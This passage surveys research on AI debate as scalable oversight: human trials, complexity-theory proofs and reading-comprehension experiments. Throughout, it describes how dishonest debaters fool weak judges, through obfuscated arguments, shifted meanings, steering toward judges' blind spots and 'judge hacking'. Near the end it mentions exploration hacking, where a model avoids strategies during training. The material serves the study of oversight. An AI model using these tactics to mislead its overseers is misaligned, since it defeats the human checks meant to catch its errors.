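Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team proposed two substitutes. The first was good-faith backtracking. Suppose a debater asks the opponent about something from round two and gets an unexpected answer. They go back to round two, the opponent commits to that answer, and they replay the debate from there. If they reach the end without going back again, each debater must have predicted every answer they wanted to use, so the effect is the same as if both had committed to their meanings in advance.

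A losing debater could abuse this by going back repeatedly, and the debate might never end. Debaters must also tell each other honestly what they have in mind, or every answer will be a surprise. The team thought it reasonable to rely on good faith, because it needed the substitute only for trials with people. But relying on good faith makes the trials a weak test of cross-examination, because a determined liar would not have cooperated.

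In the second substitute, which the team had not tried, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. A debater who suspects the opponent of changing the meaning of an earlier statement can issue a challenge. The opponent's partner then comes in, reads the debate up to that statement along with any notes the debaters made, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the opponent's partner. If the guess is right, the challenger wins the debate. The team hoped that an answer changed to fit what was said later would stand out.

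Readers of the team's account soon found a flaw. A partner who guesses blindly is right half the time, so a side with less than a 50% chance of convincing the judge should issue a challenge at once, even if a wrong guess means losing the debate. In the invented fee example, the dishonest expert beats an honest one only 30% of the time. A baseless challenge would raise this to 50%, and the $20 advantage of honesty would disappear. One commenter called the flaw fatal, because a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of success.

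The same commenter suggested asking a yes-or-no question instead, with the challenger winning only if the opponent and the partner give different answers. But a debater could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that even two honest people would disagree, such as whether a tree falling in a forest makes a sound if no one hears it. A dishonest pair might also agree to answer yes to everything, although the challenger could then word the question so that a yes would hurt their case.

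### More gaps and more rules

The work continued in 2020 with new helpers and contractors. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano list several more ways a dishonest debater could get around the rules. One was to make only true claims that together gave a false impression. The honest debater had to dispute a single claim, and none was false. To let the honest debater dispute the overall impression, they added a question to every round about which answer was better given everything in that round.

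Another trick was to keep returning to the same useless question. A dishonest debater could do this if each side had some say in what to discuss next, and the debate would never reach something the judge could understand. Under the new rule, a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is gains more by winning the debate than they give up. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds a mistake. Barnes told Filan that draws worried the team as much as dishonest wins did, since a method that usually ends in a draw is no use.

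Statements about probability needed different scoring. Suppose an honest debater accurately says that a claim is 98% likely, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. The claim turns out true 98 times in 100, and each time the dishonest debater looks slightly better, so a debater trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a proper scoring rule that measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecast over the other. If the claim is true, the outcome favours the exaggerated forecast by a factor of only about 1.02. If it is false, the outcome favours the honest forecast by a factor of 200, because the honest debater gave it a 2% chance and the dishonest one 0.01%. Those rare cases are enough to make honesty score better on average.

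### An error that the honest side could not find

All these rules assume that the honest debater knows where the opponent's argument goes wrong. Barnes discovered during the 2019 trials that this isn't always true. She was playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther out of one pipe than another. As the honest debater, she believed that without friction the water must go equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine.

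As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that if no energy is lost and the height stays the same, the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure, which would make its water squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong, but she could not identify the faulty step.

The perpetual motion argument is simpler, and a judge might have found it more convincing. But the judge would then have had to compare two whole arguments, which recursion was supposed to make unnecessary. The rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore do well with an argument so confusing that neither side could pinpoint the flaw, even though both knew there was one.

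The team found no rule to prevent this. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought people could construct such obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had studied. Their evidence was a set of written examples rather than judged debates. Barnes told Filan that they had looked over the examples and found them plausible, but had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the tactic works. Even so, she said debate was now significantly less powerful than they had hoped.

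### Ought's judges and their 650 characters

Ought was running its own trials at the same time. In 2019, it asked judges what a music critic thought of an album, but let each judge read only 650 characters of the review. Two experts could read all of it. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a wrong but plausible answer. This was a hidden-information task, but the experts could not misquote the review or lie about where a quotation came from, so the judge had some evidence to rely on, like the certificates in the used car example.

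The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. The experts gave two answers to each question, one honest and one malicious, and a new judge chose between them in the same way. This continued until judges could choose without asking more questions. Ought called this factored evaluation because it splits the evaluation of an answer into tasks that people can do without seeing the rest.

Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. It had expected participants to discover good ways of questioning the experts as they tried to win, but most of their methods were too specific to music reviews. Some were more general, such as asking each expert how likely each answer was to be right, or which procedure to use for choosing between them, but none of these seemed sufficient. People also misread questions or selected the wrong answer by accident, so Ought planned to give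 each task to several people and have them vote.

The number of questions also became unmanageable. In an extreme case, judges asked 42 further questions, and 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought responded with a version in which the two experts agree to pursue only one line of questions and accept each other's answers on the rest. This version is very close to the debates that Irving and colleagues had proposed. Ought also decided that its own staff would devise the strategies from then on and test them on smaller problems.

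Ought (2020) published results for one such smaller problem. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of supporting claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step of the case and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. Ought combined estimates from at least four judges for each step and accepted a claim only if every step passed.

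The main analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 claims, 24 of which were true. Without any evidence, people judged the claims no better than chance. To classify the claims, Ought had to decide how to combine the estimates and how high the combined estimate had to be for a step to pass. It chose the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true.

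| What the judges saw | Claims classified correctly | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| Supporting claims and quotations, one step at a time | 69% | 42% | 91% |

With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data and separately for each row of results. Choosing settings this way gave even guessing an accuracy of 55%. Other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55% for the full arguments. Ought also said it could not tell from its data whether the supporting claims helped.

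People disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read, even when it was false. In one case, an expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists, quoting a review that called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The rest of the review made it clear that the critic meant immature adults, but the clues were too spread out to fit easily into a short quotation.

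Ought looked at nine false claims that the method had accepted under one set of settings. In eight of them, judges had not noticed that essential evidence was missing. The rules made this worse because the opposing expert could reply only with quotations. That restriction stops experts from inventing evidence, but it can also stop an honest critic from explaining that a conclusion does not follow.

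Ought concluded that judges could use the method to tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that it was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. It expected longer arguments, other kinds of evidence and better instructions to help, and hoped that people could eventually use the method to judge claims about whole collections of books. The trial did not test any of this. Unlike in debate, no judge saw the whole exchange, so a debate judge might have caught some of the mistakes.

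### Playing a liar without being paid to lie

The physicist in the team's example lies, or does not bother to check, because of how the client pays. No published account of these trials mentions paying debaters according to the verdict. Barnes and colleagues thank their contractors and mention a bounty, but only as something to offer later for finding ways to defeat rules that seemed to work. Ought's participants competed to win, but Ought does not mention a bonus for winning. As far as the accounts show, dishonest debaters lied because that was their assigned role, and they earned nothing extra for being believed.

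The tactics they found are still good evidence. If people can evade a rule without being paid to, the rule probably won't hold when a fee depends on evading it. The team could also explain why a switch of meaning or a misleading framework worked, which makes it easier to look for the same tricks in a model's arguments. The debates that honest debaters won are harder to learn from, because a more motivated opponent might have found a better lie.

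We also can't tell from the OpenAI trials how often honesty wins. The team kept changing the rules, the people who designed them often tested them too, and nobody published a count of the verdicts. Even a high win rate would have applied only to lies that people can think of. Later experiments with many more debates did measure win rates.

Filan asked Barnes how anyone could be confident that rules which work for people are good enough for powerful models. Barnes did not expect to be able to offer strong assurance, but she hoped to find principled arguments that a rule excludes whole classes of dishonest strategies, which would be better than only reporting that people had tried and failed to break the rules.

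## What the mathematical proofs about debate guarantee

Barnes had some reason to hope that a principled argument could rule out whole classes of dishonest strategies. Before the trials began, researchers had used complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by how much work they take to solve, to prove that honesty is a winning strategy in an idealised debate. The proof uses a trick that lets a judge who can check only one small step settle a dispute that would take far too long to check in full.

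### Halving the dispute

Suppose two debaters disagree about how many numbers from 1 to 16 are prime. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check all sixteen. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the dishonest debater claims seven. Under the rules, a debater who claims a total must also say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The opponent then picks one half to dispute.

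The dishonest debater claims four primes in the lower half and three in the upper half. The two figures must add up to seven, or the judge would notice, so at least one is false. The honest debater knows that there are only two primes from 9 to 16 and disputes the upper half. The dishonest debater must now divide the claimed three primes between the two halves of that range, and so on.

| Range in dispute | Claimed total | Claimed split | True split |
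|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

After four rounds, the debaters disagree only about whether 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so the honest debater wins. The dishonest debater could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but the honest debater would have disputed whichever half contained it. An honest debater who defended the total of six could not be beaten this way, because the count for every half the opponent disputed would be correct.

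Each extra round doubles the range the debate can cover, so twenty rounds are enough for a million numbers and thirty for a billion. Irving and colleagues apply the same method to long simulations, such as a physical process computed step by step. One debater states the result after all the steps and after half of them, and the opponent picks the half that contains a mistake. This works only if nothing in the simulation depends on chance.

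### The 2018 theorem and its extension

Complexity theorists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work of solving it grows with the length of the question, n. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure and gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

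A judge working alone can answer questions in the class P, those that a polynomial-time procedure can solve. If a single expert supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle questions in NP, where finding the answer may be very hard but checking it is easy, as with a completed sudoku. Adding an opponent extends the range of questions further. The opening debater can win a two-statement debate if some statement defeats every possible reply, and each additional statement adds another layer of this kind.

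If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate between perfect debaters can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains every question a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that took. One example is whether the player who moves first can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Two perfect players can settle this by playing one game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

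Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that the best possible play in a debate leads to the right answer. They described this as an analogy because they did not expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. They were encouraged that, at least in theory, a judge's weakness need not limit what training can achieve.

The ordinary game also cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could find the best play by going through all possible debates one at a time, which takes a very long time but only enough memory for one debate. This limit matters when the debaters argue about something too large to describe in the transcript. Suppose a computation passes through states that are a billion digits long and the judge can read only a thousand digits. The debaters can describe the state at the halfway point only loosely. A dishonest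 debater can then use that description to mean one state when defending the first half of the computation and another when defending the second, just as "displacement" changed its meaning in the ice puzzle.

Cross-examination closes this gap in theory by letting the honest debater question copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate, which do not know which half is under attack. If the copies mostly agree on each digit of a state, the honest debater can treat their answers as a written commitment, halve the dispute as before, and show the judge any later contradiction. According to Barnes and Christiano, this extends the result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose answers have exponentially long proofs, which are too long for anyone to read but in which the judge can check any single step.

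| | Ordinary debate (PSPACE) | Debate with cross-examination (NEXP) |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible | The same, and the honest debater can also predict how copies of the opponent will answer |
| Copies | None | Cannot communicate or learn what happened later in the debate |
| Judge | Follows a polynomial-time procedure without mistakes | The same |
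| Subject of the dispute | Each intermediate state fits in the transcript | Intermediate states may be far larger than the transcript |

### When the honest debater has to guess

Both results depend on the honest debater always knowing which half contains the lie. The OpenAI team's account of its 2019 trials includes a counting problem in which the honest debater can't tell. The debaters can count exactly in short blocks of a range. For longer stretches, they have a rule of thumb that is right on average but a little off each time, though they know the exact total for the whole range.

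As an example with invented numbers, suppose the range consists of 1,024 blocks and the true total is 50,000. The dishonest debater claims 50,008 and has to split it between the two halves of the range. The rule of thumb gives 25,030 for one half and 24,966 for the other, which is 12 short of the claim, so the dishonest debater adds 6 to each and claims 25,036 and 24,972. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is too high but has to guess which, because each is 6 above the estimate and well within the usual error.

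Whichever half the honest debater chooses, the dishonest debater repeats the move. On average, the excess in the disputed part halves each round, from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1. After ten rounds, a single block remains, which the debaters can count. If the eight surplus counts lie in eight different blocks, an honest debater who guesses every time has an 8 in 1,024 chance of reaching one of them, or less than 1%. The dishonest debater therefore gets away with the lie more than 99% of the time, although both debaters knew from the start that the total was false. In the invented contest for $100, a debater facing an honest opponent would earn about $49 more by lying than by being honest.

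This is a small example of an obfuscated argument. Barnes had already encountered one in ordinary language, in the water pipes example, and Barnes and Christiano later described a general way to build them. A debater starts with an answer to defend and chooses a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The claim should support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. Eventually the argument either rests on something true or contains so many convenient false claims that it can support almost anything.

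They illustrated the difficulty with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a published factoring challenge. The honest debater says that it is not prime, citing a mathematical test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime by picking some number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no smaller prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater could say which only by learning something about the factors, which nobody can do. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof contains a mistake but that they don't know where.

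Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the reliability proof would be easy to find. They were more worried about the physics questions, where honest arguments were also long. Some already had around 30 claims when the researchers had written out less than half of the argument, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps, and each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the argument is sound only 37% of the time. A judge therefore cannot dismiss an opponent who says it probably has a flaw somewhere.

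Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have only polynomial computing power, debate can establish only what lies in the class MA, which is roughly the set of questions for which someone could write down a proof that an ordinary computer with access to random numbers could check. There then seems to be little reason to hold a debate, because developers with enough computing power to check the whole proof could have both debaters write out everything and use a model trained to imitate a human checker to check it. Barnes and Christiano also thought that experts are often entitled to 90% confidence in an answer without being able to give an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A doctor or an engineer may rely on a sense of what usually happens, which need not have the structure of any argument they could write down.

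A debate can also be too short to lead the judge to the truth, even when the debaters know everything. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debates in which the two sides reveal true facts one at a time and the judge updates a belief after each. It proposes rating a set of rules by how accurate the most persuasive answer is. That accuracy depends heavily on how the facts combine to determine the true answer. Suppose the question is whether an even number of ten switches are on, and each is equally likely to be on or off. A judge who has seen nine of them still has only a 50% chance of being right. But when the question is about a sum in which a few large items count most, the debaters will reveal those items early and the judge will end up close to the truth.

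### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, set out to make the guarantee hold for debaters with limited computing power. They wanted a game in which an honest debater can win with not much more work than it takes to solve the problem. They also wanted the number of human judgments to stay constant, however long the computation. Their solution does away with halving. In outline, it works like this:

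1. One debater writes out the complete argument, including the answer a person would give wherever the argument depends on human judgment.
2. The opponent goes through the argument and points to a step that is wrong, or accepts the whole.
3. The judge checks only that step, and asks a person if the step depends on human judgment.

In the counting problem, the dishonest debater would have to state a figure for each of the 1,024 blocks. The honest debater would count the blocks one by one and be certain to find a false figure. That is a lot of counting, but both sides would do about the same amount of work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of a model that drafts a legal contract. A person could judge the entire contract by looking at a few sentences, however long it was. They extended the proof to people who do not always give the same answer to the same question, and wrote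 this part in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

This requires somebody to write the complete argument in terms that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this can be impossible in practice even when the model's own reasoning is short. If the length of the human version grows as the cube of the length of the model's version, for instance, a thousand steps for the model become a billion for a person. The debaters would then need to explore the long version without writing it out. But the natural ways to do that involve breaking the problem into parts, which lets a dishonest debater obfuscate again.

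### Making the other side find the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to breaking problems into parts but gave the two debaters different jobs. The prover defends an answer. The estimator does not have to find a flaw in the prover's argument, and only says how likely each part is to be true. A round goes as follows:

1. The prover breaks the claim into several smaller claims that together support it.
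2. The estimator gives a probability for each smaller claim.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That smaller claim becomes the subject of the next round, until the debaters reach one that a person can judge.

In earlier versions of debate, the opponent chose which claim to attack, so an honest opponent lost if nobody could find the flaw. Here the prover has to show that the estimator made a mistake, and the estimator wins if neither can find one. For example, the prover might claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X. The estimator knows that one of these claims is false but not which, so it gives each a 50% chance of being true. To win, the prover would have to say which probability is too low. The prover cannot factor the number either, so it can only guess, and the obfuscated argument gains it nothing on average.

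Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can defend against a dishonest prover in this way without much more computing power than the prover has. Complexity theorists call such a guarantee soundness, meaning that false claims lose. But a dishonest estimator can use the same defence against an honest prover. It can slightly understate the probability of every part, so that no single figure is wrong enough to be worth disputing, and then say that the argument as a whole is doubtful.

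An honest prover is therefore sure to win only with a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on whether the main claim holds. Suppose an argument has 100 parts and an estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. If the conclusion needs all 100 parts, it could fail every time, because exactly one part could always be false, with each part equally likely to be the false one. If the conclusion needs any 60 parts, it fails only when at least 41 are false. On average only one is false, so this happens at most about 2.4% of the time, even if the errors tend to occur together.

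Stability resembles an exception that Barnes and Christiano had already allowed, for arguments robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with a programmer who submits a large software change. A reviewer may not be able to find a bug but can ask for tests, and enough tests can make it likely that the code works even if no single test is conclusive. The prover needs only one stable argument, even if there are also unstable ones. If every argument that the prover could efficiently find is unstable, the prover loses even when the claim is true. The researchers accept this because the protocol cannot tell true claims from false ones when the arguments for both are unstable. Nobody knows how many questions that matter in practice have stable arguments.

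The main theorem in the paper's first version was wrong because its definition of stability used how likely each part was given the others, instead of how likely it was on its own. Chen, Li and Xun, who later joined the paper, found the error, and the July 2026 revision corrects the definition and proof.

Others have asked whether the second expert is necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with a single prover for computations that use human judgment, the same setting as doubly-efficient debate. If those guarantees held in practice, a payment rule might keep one expert honest without a rival.

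### How much the judge has to read

The proofs above show that a judge needs to check very little, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little. It defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of binary digits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of deciding correctly.

Suppose a computation consists of 1,024 elementary operations, each of which combines two binary digits into one. One debater writes down the result of every operation. The opponent names an operation whose result is wrong, which takes ten digits because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The judge can check the objection by reading thirteen digits in total, which are those ten, the claimed result of the operation, and its two inputs. For a computation with s operations, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 digits, rounded up, so a million operations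 require 23.

The judge cannot do much better. If the right answer can depend on any of the n digits in the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n digits from the question and the debate combined, or about 20 for a question a million digits long. A judge who chooses at random what to read, and accepts being wrong up to a third of the time, can read at most about three fewer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any problem debate can solve efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of digits proportional to log n.

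They give a figure of around 20 queries for a million-digit question, however hard the problem, but strictly that is the minimum. The number their proof guarantees to be enough depends on how complicated it is to judge the debate in the ordinary way. If that took a trillion operations, the number would be 43, which is still tiny. A larger reservation is that this proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge's work stays this small when debaters are limited. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the search for protocols in which a person has to answer only a few questions.

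### Judges with blind spots

Having less to read does not help a judge who gets the one decisive step wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal analyses of debate treat a person's judgments as defining what is correct. So the proofs show that debate leads to the answer those judgments imply, which is the true answer only if the judgments are sound.

Even a small error rate can be serious, because a judge's average accuracy on steps picked at random is a poor guide to its accuracy on steps picked by a debater. Suppose a judge decides 99% of individual steps correctly but always gets the other 1% wrong. Among a million steps that might appear in an argument, there are 10,000 on which a lie will succeed. A dishonest debater can build an argument whose only false step is one of these, and the judge will rule for the dishonest debater even though the honest one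 has correctly identified the false step.

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, describes debaters steering arguments towards the judge's blind spots in this way. He proposes juries as a partial remedy. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right 78% of the time. But on a question where a common bias leaves each juror right only 40% of the time, a majority does worse than a single juror and is right 35% of the time.

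Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) developed the argument under the name of judge hacking. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested juries of language models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They told most of the models to start from a particular belief, which was sometimes false. When all jurors were copies of one model and most shared a false belief, voting preserved the error, and a jury of seven did no better than a jury of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% among seven different jurors but did not help seven similar ones. The different jurors varied in both persona and underlying model, so it is unclear which kind of variety mattered. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters defended fixed claims. A debater who could search for a claim that fools the whole jury would be a harder test.

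It is also hard to find out how often a judge errs on the questions that matter. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looked for assumptions about human error that are plausible in advance and that experiments can verify. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone could verify the assumed error rate when many of the questions we would want people to judge have no independent source of truth. Experiments can measure errors on questions with known answers, but someone then has to argue that the judge does no worse on the others, and a debater has an incentive to look for questions on which the judge does worse.

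### Equilibria, people and training

Unlike a trial, a proof rules out every lie, including those nobody has thought of, and it applies to both people and models if they meet its conditions. This makes the proofs the strongest support for the idea that a rule could work on both. The counterexamples also apply to both. The counting problem defeats any honest debater who can only estimate, so it would be a mistake to blame Barnes's trouble with the water pipes on human weakness and expect a cleverer model to avoid it. A cleverer model would find some flaws that she could not, but its opponent could also build larger arguments.

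Models can meet some of the conditions more easily than people can. Cross-examination requires copying a debater, which is impossible with a person, and few people would write out a million steps for a doubly-efficient debate. Other conditions are hard for both, especially that everyone plays as well as possible. In the OpenAI trials, honest debaters failed to keep dishonest ones to the point even when a better reply must have existed.

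Models have to learn to play well through training, and none of these theorems shows that they will. The result for prover–estimator debate concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then chooses the best response to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct their estimator by playing that prover against itself many times, so the construction works only once the prover's strategy is fixed, but in self-play both sides keep changing.

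Researchers who want to use these results to argue that a system is safe therefore list successful training as a separate assumption. The speaker in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* says that all approximate equilibria of the game are honest if arguments are stable, but that one also needs to know that the model converges. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, assume that someone will solve exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training, so training never rewards them. A model that never tried honest arguments could keep winning with dishonest ones, even in a game where honesty would have beaten them.

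## One reading task, first with human experts and then with models

The closest anyone has come to giving people and models the same problem is a series of experiments between 2022 and 2024 on a reading test called QuALITY. Freelance writers, student debaters, prompted language models and finally models trained to win debates all argued about the same kind of question, one about a story that the judge could not read freely.

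*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) collects multiple-choice questions about texts that average 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The people who wrote and checked the questions had read the whole text. Others, working under a tight time limit, could answer only half of the questions, so skimming is often not enough. Humans scored 93.5%, compared with 55.4% for the models tested.

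For each question, the debate experiments kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and dropped the other two. In one story, "The Cool War", a Russian spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents in Stockholm, and the question is why. The wrong answer is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. Pashkov even tells them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The right answer is that he wanted scapegoats. He takes an invoice from their room and later leaves it in a stolen car, and the Cubans are arrested. A judge who sees only the remark about disturbances will probably choose the wrong answer.

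### Freelance writers paid by the verdict

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through a freelancing website. Each writer read a story and, for each question, argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three short quotations as evidence. The two arguments appeared side by side, and neither writer replied to the other.

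The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they got it right. They had 90 seconds per question and could look at the story during that time. Depending on the condition, they saw only the story, the story with the writers' quotations, or the story with quotations and arguments. For about half the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, quotations raised judges' accuracy from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3%, but adding arguments did not raise it further (71.7%). In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the 91 judges who replied said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

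One possible reason was that nobody had pointed out the flaws in the false arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also used better judges, the best 16 of 32 freelancers, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges could abstain, though at first abstaining was worthwhile only if they were less than 60% sure.

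| What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations from the opening round | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| The same, with opening arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Quotations from both rounds | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| The same, with arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

If anything, the arguments did slight harm, though the differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers made abstaining more rewarding, judges were wrong about 13% of the time with or without arguments.

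The judges could look up the story, so the arguments had to be more useful than a few minutes of searching. The questions may also have contributed to the result. In a sample of the debates, the researchers found that some questions had one plainly false answer, and writers who had to defend it took facts out of context or lied. Other questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to interpretation, and an honest expert has little to refute when the opponent's answer is merely less complete.

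These are the only experiments in the series with a stated bonus for winning over judges. In the one-turn study, writers earned $18 per story plus a bonus for each judge who chose the answer they had defended, 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect. Bonuses averaged $7.43 per story. In the two-turn study, the rates were 20 and 75 cents. The researchers paid more for incorrect answers because they are harder to defend.

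Because sides were assigned, this payment rule gave writers a reason to work hard at lying. It would have been a bad rule for experts who could choose their side. If seven judges in ten pick the right answer, a writer in the one-turn study could expect 7 cents per judge for defending the truth and 15 cents for defending the falsehood. Lying paid better whenever more than one judge in six fell for it. The experiments therefore tested whether arguments from two motivated advocates help a judge, and on this task they did not. They did not test whether a fee can make an expert honest, even though the money was real.

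### Student debaters and a judge who cannot see the story

A year later, Michael and colleagues got a better result with different rules. Their judges could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The judge could ask questions after every round and decided when the debate should end, so a debater who lied always risked another rebuttal. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine.

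The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with years of practice in Jewish legal argument. In consultancy, the single expert had twice as much space per turn as each debater had in a debate.

All the participants were employees of the university. Judges earned an hourly wage that did not depend on their score. The researchers describe the debaters' incentives as a score, a leaderboard for each role and a request to get the highest average they could. They mention no bonus for winning. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave their answer. A final probability of 50% scored −1, 90% scored −0.15 and 10% scored −3.3. A liar with an even chance of ending at 90% or 10% would therefore have done better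 on average to keep the judge at 50%, whereas under a winner-takes-all fee the two options would be worth the same.

These debaters were competitive people playing a game they were good at, and the score evidently mattered to some of them. At least one debater on the correct side lied because it seemed the best way to win. But no experiment in this series compared paid debaters with unpaid ones, so we can't tell how much they were motivated by money, by rivalry or by doing what the researcher asked.

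Michael and colleagues ran the same two conditions with GPT-4 as the expert, always with human judges.

| | Sessions | Judge was right | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The ten-point advantage of human debate is encouraging but tentative. It was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but only just remained so when the researchers allowed for differences between judges. They also added consultancy four months into the project, by which time the mix of participants had changed, and did not assign everything at random.

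The last column also shows a weakness that accuracy doesn't measure. Judges were scored the same way as debaters, by the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, and only the judges of human debates beat that on average. The other judges were right at least 74% of the time, but they were too confident when they were wrong and took too long to decide. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

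The researchers published all four versions of the question about Pashkov as an example of debate succeeding where consultancy failed. In the human debate, the honest student quoted the passage in which Pashkov leaves the invoice in the stolen car. The judge, who had earlier put the right answer at 30%, ended at 99%. In the human consultancy, a student defended the wrong answer and seemed very obliging, supplying long quotations on request. When the judge asked what someone might say for the other answer, the student mentioned that the Cubans were arrested with weapons. But the student never quoted the passage about the car, and the judge settled on the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

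This was typical of how consultancy failed. In 52% of its mistaken verdicts, the judge had not managed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in a third, the judge had stopped after one round or right after changing their mind. Michael and colleagues expected more skilled debaters to overlook less, but acknowledged that a more skilled liar might find tricks that their students had missed or given up on too easily.

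### Is a consultant who lies half the time a fair comparison?

Michael and colleagues acknowledged that a real adviser does not pick answers by tossing a coin, and that a model that already tells the truth most of the time would give its users much better results than this baseline suggests.

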